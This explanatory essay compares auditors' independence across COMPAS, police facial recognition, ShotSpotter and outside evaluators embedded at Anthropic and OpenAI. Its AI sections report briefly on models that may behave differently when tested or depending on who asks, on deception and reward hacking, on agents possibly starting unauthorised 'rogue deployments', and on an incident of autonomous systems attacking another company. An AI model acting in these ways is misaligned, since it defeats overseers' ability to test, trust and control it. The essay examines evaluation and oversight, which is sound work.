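COMPAS scores a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Officials in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. Its analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending and any score above "low" as a prediction of it.

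ProPublica concluded in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had been rated higher risk, was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the right comparison was predictive value, the share of people rated higher risk who went on to reoffend. That was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk rating was about equally predictive for both groups.

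| Commissioner | Question | Data | Headline figure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProPublica | Of people who did not reoffend, how many had COMPAS rated higher risk? | Broward County scores and arrest records | 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants | Biased against Black defendants |
| Northpointe | Of people rated higher risk, how many reoffended? | The same records, which ProPublica had published | 63% of Black and 59% of white defendants | Not biased |

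Both calculations can be right when one group has a higher base rate, meaning a larger share of its members reoffend. Suppose a score rates 100 people in each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 40 | 20 |
| Rated high risk but do not reoffend | 20 | 10 |
| Predictive value | 40 ÷ 60 = 67% | 20 ÷ 30 = 67% |
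| False positive rate | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 10 ÷ 70 = 14% |

The score is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's measure. It also misses a third of reoffenders in each. But a member of Group A who will not reoffend is three and a half times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar member of Group B. A general formula explains why:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

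If a score has the same predictive value for two groups and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but the groups have different base rates of reoffending, their false positive rates must differ unless the predictive value is 100%. The designer could lower Group A's false positive rate to 14% and keep its predictive value at 67%, but the score would then miss about 81% of the group's reoffenders instead of 33%.

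In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the rate for Black defendants had also been 39%, with precision and the false negative rate unchanged, their false positive rate would have been about 27% instead of 45%. By this calculation, most of the gap ProPublica reported comes from the difference in reoffending rates. ProPublica also compared defendants of similar age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score.

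The choice between these measures depends on which mistake matters more. Defendants who will not reoffend have good reason to care about their chance of being wrongly labeled high risk, while a judge who sees a high score needs to know how likely defendants with that score are to reoffend. Both measures also use arrests to determine who reoffended. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the records exaggerate the racial difference in reoffending rates, and neither ProPublica nor Northpointe could correct for crimes that led to no arrest.

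COMPAS is the clearest case of a dispute over which criterion to apply, because both sides used the same records. ProPublica published the predictive values, which helped Northpointe, alongside the measure it preferred.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that the reporters made a mistake when building their two-year dataset, which put the overall reoffending rate at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error also inflated the base rates given above and affected the predictive values, but it barely changed the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. An outsider could find the error because ProPublica had released its data.

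### Facial recognition in London

Live facial recognition compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alerts officers to possible matches. London's Metropolitan Police ran ten trials between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six. Fussey and Murray observed these trials from police control rooms and in the street, attended briefings and read internal documents. The police gave them access, but a research council paid for the work.

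The system produced 42 matches that the researchers could analyse. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and lost four people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that eight matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

Eight of 42 is 19%, but nobody checked the identities of 20 of the people the system matched. In theory it could have been right about all 20, which would raise the figure to 67%. Fussey and Murray warn that their figure covers only verified matches. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, nevertheless reported that they had found the system "81 per cent inaccurate". He also wrote that the police had commissioned the report, but the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019) describes it as independently funded.

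The police later used Home Office money to hire the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test a newer version of the software. Mansfield (2023) explains in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* that the laboratory sent test subjects through the crowds at five police deployments in London and Cardiff, then ran the video against watchlists that included their photographs. Because the laboratory knew which faces the system should recognise, it could count the ones the system missed, which observers in a control room could not do.

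| Commissioner | Question | Data | Headline figure | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers Fussey and Murray, with a research council grant | Did the police run the trials lawfully and well? | Six trials, 2018–2019, and police documents | 8 of 42 matches verified as correct | Police should stop the trials until they address the concerns |
| London and South Wales police, who hired Mansfield's laboratory | How accurate is the software, and for whom? | Test subjects at five deployments, 2022 | 89% recognised; 1 in 6,000 passers-by falsely matched | Fair across race and sex at the default setting |

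The two headline figures have different denominators. The Essex researchers divided correct matches by all matches, while the laboratory divided false matches by all passers-by who were not on the watchlist. Mansfield cites earlier results for an older version of the software, which recognised about 72% of people on the watchlist and falsely matched about one passer-by in 1,000.

Suppose 10,000 people walk past and five of them are on the watchlist. The older version would produce about ten false matches and between three and four correct ones, so roughly three quarters of its alerts would be wrong. Even with an error rate of one in 1,000, the police could stop more innocent people than wanted ones. The newer version would produce about two false matches and between four and five correct ones.

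### The match threshold

The laboratory's conclusion about fairness depends on a threshold that the police control. The software gives each pair of faces a similarity score and sends an alert if the score passes that threshold. With a higher threshold, the software makes fewer false matches but misses more people on the watchlist.

| Threshold | False matches against the largest watchlist, 178,000 faces |
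|---|---|
| 0.64 or higher | None |
| 0.62 | One test subject |
| 0.60, the default | Seven test subjects, with no significant difference between groups |
| 0.58 and 0.56 | More test subjects, with Black subjects significantly more likely to be among them |

Seven false matches are too few to rule out a large difference between groups at the 0.60 threshold. Suppose a third of the test subjects were Black and four of the seven false matches involved them. Black subjects would then have had false matches more than two and a half times as often as everyone else, but even if the true rates were equal, chance would produce at least four such matches about 17% of the time. The laboratory's finding of "no significant difference" at this threshold therefore reflects how rare false matches were and doesn't show that they were equally common in every group.

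Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.60 or higher. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* summarised the finding fairly, saying that there are settings without a statistically significant difference. South Wales's chief constable went further, saying in a statement quoted by Perala (2023) that the study confirmed that "the way South Wales Police uses the technology does not discriminate". "The way" may have referred to the threshold, but few readers would have known that.

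The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2023) read the same report as confirming "significant race and sex biases" that settings could reduce. The group's claim about race is accurate at low thresholds, but the report's key findings identify no significant difference by sex. Both sides thus found a sentence to quote in the commissioned report, and each left out a qualification.

The Essex and laboratory reports differ mostly because they addressed different questions, and partly because the laboratory tested newer software. Fussey and Murray thought it "highly possible" that a court would find the trials unlawful, because no law explicitly authorised them. They also saw police stop people because of outdated watchlist entries. Better software would have solved neither problem. The two teams also had different kinds of access, which mattered too. The researchers saw how officers behaved, while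 the laboratory controlled who walked past the camera.

The Home Office has since ordered similar tests of other software. It commissioned a test of the Police National Database's search tool in winter 2023, partly to help police understand and reduce bias, according to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*. The National Physical Laboratory (2025) carried out that test and another on Idemia's software. A police body then commissioned a test of Corsight's live system, which the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reported in March.

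All these tests reused the images collected for the 2023 study, which makes products easier to compare but also repeats the study's omissions. The 2023 analysis divided people into only three groups: Asian, Black and white. The laboratory once had a single contract for this work and now has repeat clients in police and government.

### Signs of shading

The clearest exaggeration by an official came from a public auditor with no client to please. In the New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, Brad Lander, the politician who ran the office, said that false positives sent police to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time". His own auditors had found that only 5% of alerts in June 2023 were unfounded. Lander added the 82% that their report listed separately as unconfirmed, some of which may have been gunfire.

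The strongest sign that a paid auditor shaded its findings is an inconsistency in Edgeworth Analytics' work for ShotSpotter. When Edgeworth criticised the MacArthur study, it argued that a lack of evidence did not make an alert false, yet its own audits counted an alert as correct if nobody had complained about it. Both positions favour ShotSpotter. Edgeworth may sincerely hold them, just as forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them apparently believed their own conclusions. It also disclosed that its figures relied on client reports, so careful readers could see the weakness.

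SoundThinking is selective about public auditors as well. In *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood*, the company fairly objects that the Inspector General audited how police used the tool, not how well it worked, and that the data were incomplete. But its *Gunshot Detection Technology* page lists a report by Pittsburgh's elected controller among the studies it says support ShotSpotter.

Auditors sometimes report findings that are unwelcome to their clients. Mansfield told the police that their software falsely matched more Black people at low thresholds. He also reported that it recognised only 83% of subjects under 20, compared with 90% of older ones. Crowding on the day many of the youngest took part explains some of that gap.

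A review that ShotSpotter requested in 2019 also had some unwelcome findings. The Policing Project at New York University's law school examined the company's privacy risks. According to the New York City Comptroller, the reviewers considered the risks relatively limited but warned that someone could conceivably use the sensors for "deliberate voice surveillance". They recommended that ShotSpotter store less audio and keep the sensors' locations secret, and the company says it adopted their recommendations. New York police do not know exactly where the sensors are, which helps protect privacy but made it harder for the Comptroller's staff to check whether the sensors were in the right places.

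## Outside evaluators at frontier AI companies

An outsider who wants to examine an unreleased AI model needs permission from the company that built it, whereas New York's Comptroller did not need the police department's permission to audit its ShotSpotter contract. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. Some of these evaluators refuse payment, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But the company still decides who comes in, what they see and how long they stay, and it can remove material from their reports.

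### Working without a fee

METR, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic that autumn, accepts no compensation for evaluating models or companies' risks. Donations pay for most of its work, but it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

Companies give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units they use to measure model usage. METR calls the quantity significant and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A dispute with a company could therefore deprive METR of resources for its other work, as well as the chance to carry out an assessment.

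In the earlier model of the auditor's choice, V stood for the future fees a client would bring, but for METR it is mostly future access to models. Of the 15 model evaluation reports listed on METR's website, 12 came from partnerships with the developer. The other three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can sometimes test a model without the developer's help after release, but not while the developer is still working on it.

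Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body and one of METR's donors, is in a similar position. It does not need the companies' money because taxpayers fund it, but it has relied on the companies to share unreleased models voluntarily. It lacks the kind of power that let the Netherlands Court of Audit inspect the police's crime predictions regardless of whether the police liked the result.

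### Why evaluators want to work inside

Until recently, outsiders usually tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why that is too late and too narrow. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, so the model could do serious harm inside the company first. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

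Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose during development, long before the final version, so testing only that version could not have caught it.

The evaluator's identity may also affect the results. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, reported that models behave slightly differently depending on who appears to be asking. If a model is more careful with a known safety group than with an ordinary customer, the group's results will overstate how careful it is in ordinary use. Financial auditors don't have this problem, because a ledger doesn't change depending on who reads it. An evaluator with access to records of ordinary use can check for this by comparing the model's behaviour there with its behaviour under test.

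### What each evaluator can see and publish

Outside evaluators' terms vary widely, even within one company. The table draws on Anthropic's announcements, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the terms that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Company's control over the report | What the evaluator can publish |
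|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | Can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report | Its conclusions, whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months; selected models, training records and approved employees | Can request redaction of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; can request a delay | Two reports, including an explanation of what it could not assess |
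| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions of a model and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can redact confidential information and request a delay | Its own report |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models and selected safety tests | Can request redaction of non-public information and a delay; bars results on internal-only models | Its own report on released models |
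| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Can redact confidential information and request a delay | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Anthropic works with METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Like the big accounting firms, a consultancy can sell a client other services, so it has more ways to gain from a satisfied client than a nonprofit that refuses fees.

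The Goodfire arrangement looks most like consultancy. Its researchers will help OpenAI find and fix problems while it trains models, and OpenAI's staff will use most of the findings. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work but welcomes the extra help. This work may well make the models safer, but it gives people outside OpenAI only weak evidence about how safe the models are.

### METR's pilot with four companies

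METR has said that its need for access affected its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public details it could disclose, and then wrote a public report on all four.

The companies that gave METR access had no right to approve its public report, though they received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluations for approval. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down.

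METR let any company leave the pilot silently until the company approved the use of its information. A company that expected to look bad could therefore withdraw, and readers would not learn that it had taken part. If the weakest companies are the most likely to leave, those that remain will look better than the industry as a whole. A newspaper investigating the same companies could report which ones had refused to answer.

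METR wrote that its work relied on strong relationships with companies, and that this had influenced both the silent exit and smaller decisions.

- It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main findings.
- It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.
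- It mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some supporting details disappeared without notice.

A careful auditor should leave out an unflattering claim it cannot support. But it should also leave out flattering claims that are weak and irrelevant, and METR does not describe applying the same test to those. Comparisons between companies would have been useful to governments and customers, and discouraging them mainly helps the company that would have ranked last.

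METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Few auditors publish an account of their own compromises, as METR did. The forensic experts who favoured the side that hired them mostly seem not to have noticed their bias, and HireVue and ORCAA never published the terms of their contract. METR's admission shows that a relationship can shape a report even without a fee. Readers can't tell how large the effect was, because they have no version of the report written without those concerns to compare it with.

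### A critical review before the doors opened

In May 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). Anthropic already knew that METR would criticise it publicly. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with that conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

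Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people at the company used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and how it framed its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

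METR published two versions of the review. The first, which it recommended to readers, assessed Anthropic's report as originally written, and the second took account of changes Anthropic planned to make. Publishing the first version prevented a common problem with reviews that a company sees early, where the company corrects its errors and the published review no longer mentions them.

About three months later, METR's staff began work in Anthropic's offices. METR had evidently kept its access despite the critical review, so D, the added chance of losing a client after a bad report, may be lower at Anthropic than the earlier model implies. But one case is weak evidence, and METR had agreed with Anthropic on the most important question. Finding that the AI model was dangerous would have tested the relationship much more.

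### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next assignment was to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI helps a company build better AI, which then speeds up the work further, progress could outpace safety measures.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so the assessment took roughly half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

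Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for METR in October, two months after work on this assessment began. The phrase overstates the access METR had for the assessment. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR mainly measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

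| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look too large. Alternatively, other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The figures in the table also don't show what caused the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%, but said the estimate was substantially uncertain.

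### What Anthropic redacted

METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is plausible, because details of how a company trains its models could help competitors and, if AI progress is already dangerously fast, make the danger worse. But Anthropic also has commercial reasons for secrecy, and an outsider who sees only the redacted text cannot tell which redactions prevented harm and which protected its business.

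METR used its right to disclose redactions at the top of the report, and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In the four-company pilot, METR decided for itself which redactions were important enough to mention. This time it says it described every redaction important to its conclusions, though it found some hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted hidden.

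The right to disclose redactions lets an evaluator tell readers that evidence is missing from its report. Suppose an evaluator bases a conclusion on five pieces of evidence and the company removes the best three. Readers who do not know this would judge the conclusion on the remaining two, and might think the evaluator careless or, if those two looked strong, overestimate its confidence. A notice would let them know that the conclusion rests mainly on evidence they have not seen, though they still could not check that evidence.

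Readers would have had good reason to check the redacted evidence in this case. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. A trusted auditor's summary may be enough when the evidence points clearly one way, but another expert might reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same ambiguous evidence.

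Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had made a similar argument six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She wrote that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also do not make standard safety claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. In her view, the science does not yet justify talk of "auditing" and "verifying", and nobody can develop good standards from judgements whose basis is hidden.

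Anthropic says some of its safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shares that information with evaluators rather than the public and has them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. The November report included the conclusions but only some of the evidence. It still disclosed more than Anthropic's own report, as METR's second publication that day showed.

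### The early-warning threshold

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with a private version of the same report and other internal information. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is meant to draw attention to a danger before it becomes severe.

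Much of the difference between the two versions concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

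According to Brinsa, METR used the private figures to calculate that one early indicator pointed to research moving 1.97 times as fast. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in this kind of estimate, and the confidence interval for METR's own main analysis ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's public statement matched its best estimate, so it was not false. But it left out the doubt, much as HireVue's press release left out the limits in ORCAA's report. Anyone willing to sign an agreement could compare HireVue's press release with the report. In Anthropic's case, discovering the omission required inside access and telling the public about it required the right to publish, and METR had both. Anthropic could have redacted the private figures, but it evidently left in enough of them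 for readers to follow the argument.

METR could say in its review that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, but it had no power to make the company act accordingly. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when a model has reached it.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* is narrower. Before starting, Transluce said its access was "not comparable" to an employee's.

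Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and "reward hacking", in which a model scores well without properly doing the task. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

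OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security risks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are sensible, but the approval requirement gives OpenAI a say in which individuals audit it, as well as which organisation does. A refusal on security grounds would also be hard for an outsider to challenge.

The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even if one turned out to be much more deceptive than the released models. Apollo Research worries most about internal models because companies may use them for a long time before anyone outside can test them. Banning publication of all these results goes further than redacting sensitive details, though OpenAI can reasonably argue that results on an unreleased model would reveal its plans to competitors.

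The full, unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. This lets the evaluator appeal when its contact at the company refuses a request. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so the public must trust it to act on findings they cannot see.

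### Talking to employees

Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as saying that, under its agreement with OpenAI, it cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that OpenAI skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. Apollo would ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for proof in the test records. If it found none, it could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour and honest mistakes, but it also lets the company keep damaging testimony out of a report when no document supports it.

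Employees may also hesitate to talk to evaluators. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee with a complaint about management would probably not want management to know about the conversation beforehand.

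Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help evaluators because "they tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Evaluators may manage without Slack if they already know which documents to request, but they can't request documents they don't know exist.

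OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can get statements from the company about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing its safety claims.

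Scope is less of a problem for METR's work at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the subject, its largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, but METR will decide what to look for in it. Choosing the largest run also gives OpenAI less opportunity to pick one likely to look good, as a company with ten hiring tools can when it picks one for an audit.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the agreement. In September, Apollo argued that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's, but seven weeks later it accepted less. Accepting may have been right, since refusing would have left it without access to most of this material. The decision also shows how little an evaluator can do when a company offers less access than the evaluator thinks it needs. Transluce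 expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

### The White House Accord and the bank examiner

Both companies have agreed in principle to outside evaluation. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, AI companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The Accord does not define "independent", so a company could apply the term to a nonprofit that refuses its money, a consultancy that depends on that money, or both.

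Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly meets the Accord, which requires little, but falls short of Altman's September promise. OpenAI referred to the Accord when it announced the programme but did not mention the promise, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from it.

Anthropic has published a stricter test, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, so it passes the financial part. But it could not assess Anthropic's unreleased models without access from Anthropic, and whether it passes the operational part depends on whether that counts as dependence.

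Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes station inside banks. In a September essay quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), he proposed that every frontier company give evaluators ongoing access to check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains models. He committed Anthropic to giving this access whether or not other companies did.

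The comparison with bank supervisors fits the daily work fairly well. Both kinds of examiner sit among employees, learn how the organisation operates and see documents that the public never will. But METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it, whereas a bank supervisor has legal powers and can order changes or impose penalties. The bank also cannot remove the supervisor for writing a critical report.

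METR can be more open than bank supervisors in the United States, whose reports on individual banks are generally confidential. It publishes its assessments and can disclose that Anthropic has redacted them. Bank examiners have less need for publicity because they can compel a bank to fix a problem. METR has no such power and relies almost entirely on public attention to get its findings acted on, so redactions weaken it more than they would weaken a regulator.

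### AEF-1 and conflicts of interest

Evaluators have written a standard for their own independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, to which several of them belong, publishes AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions for third-party evaluations. It bars the company being evaluated from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and requires the evaluator to clearly disclose possible conflicts of interest. Evaluators fill in a checklist, and Transluce plans to use the standard to document its terms at OpenAI.

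In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard has large gaps. One item asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors. Someone who left the company last month, recently finished consulting for it, or has a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.

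Bak-Coleman's best example comes from METR's November assessment. One of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No". An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason not to annoy it. But Bak-Coleman knew about the talks because METR had disclosed them elsewhere in the same report. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest, and in this case it disclosed more than the checklist required. Disclosure lets readers discount a finding, but the evaluator still has the same incentive.

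Past employment is harder to interpret, because a former employee may still have friends at the company but may also have left because of disagreements with it. Bak-Coleman names Tom Cunningham, an economist who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the four-company report. That report's checklist did not mention his recent job at OpenAI, which readers would want to know about whatever his reasons for leaving. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so the company has at least recognised the problem.

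An evaluator may also be partly owned by a competitor of the company it assesses. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose such a stake but, according to Bak-Coleman, does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds the stake. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire therefore has commercial links to both companies, which could bias its assessment of OpenAI in opposite directions.

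Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. METR refuses money from employees of frontier companies, but an investor who works elsewhere could gain just as much from a favourable report. Donors do not grant access or edit the report, so they have less direct influence than clients, but an evaluator that depends on a few large gifts could still hesitate to disappoint the people who gave them.

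Bak-Coleman's remaining complaint, that the standard cannot deal with future access, is probably the most serious, and it may be one that no checklist can fix. An evaluator that sells its shares and refuses a fee still has an interest in being allowed back next year, because it needs access to do its work. METR's account of the four-company pilot supports him, since it describes a report that changed in several small ways for the sake of relationships.

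### Social ties

Gyges, who writes the Very Sane AI newsletter, argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and too many personal connections to the people it examines, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some of those employees.

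Gyges compares this with accountancy, where an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would generally have a conflict of interest. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from judging Anthropic under that standard. He praises METR's candour but thinks its disclosure understates the problem.

Ties like these can lead to what scholars of regulation call cultural capture. An overseer who shares an office, a vocabulary and friends with the people it oversees gradually comes to find their assumptions reasonable, even if nobody offers it a bribe or a job. METR and many Anthropic employees already agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so METR may be well placed to notice if Anthropic neglects that danger. But it may be less likely to question beliefs the two groups share, such as that a safety-minded company should be building advanced AI, or that loss of control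 deserves more attention than harm to workers or consumers.

Gyges wrote in September, before METR's November reports. The reports weaken his claim that METR would be no check at all, since METR publicly questioned whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold and told readers how much evidence the company had removed. They don't weaken his point about authority, because Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time. Two and a half people are also very few to examine a company whose research is moving twice as fast as before.

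Evaluators with no connections to the industry would avoid these ties but might miss more. Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and many of the people who have it learned it at an AI company or alongside people who did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. If a second group with fewer friends at Anthropic could repeat METR's analysis on the same data, readers could better judge how much those friendships matter.

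## Ways to make the auditor independent of the audited party

A second evaluator at Anthropic would still be there only at Anthropic's invitation. Making an auditor independent means taking at least one decision away from the audited party, such as who does the audit, who pays for it or who publishes the report. Some reforms let the audited party keep those decisions and instead try to make a slanted report riskier for the auditor.

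The earlier model of the auditor's choice helps to compare reforms. A reform can lower D, the added chance of losing the client after a bad report, or V, the value of that client's future work. It can also raise q, the chance that somebody catches a shaded report, or L, what the auditor then loses. Most reforms change only one or two of these, so if a regulator adopts just one reform, a company can often get around it.

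### Letting someone else choose the auditor

Under third-party assignment, a regulator or another outside body picks the auditor and the company must accept the choice, which brings D close to zero. The best evidence comes from the experiment in Gujarat, although it made three other changes alongside assignment.

When drivers can choose their vehicle inspector instead of being assigned one, they tend to pick lenient ones, according to studies reviewed in *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022). They are also less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Strict stations therefore lose business, even though each driver is worth little to them.

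A company can still obstruct an auditor it did not choose, for example by answering questions slowly or handing over poorly documented data. Assigned auditors therefore also need a legal right of access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditing practice already allows.

The assigning body also has to know which auditors are competent, because random assignment from a list of weak auditors would produce reports that are independent but unreliable.

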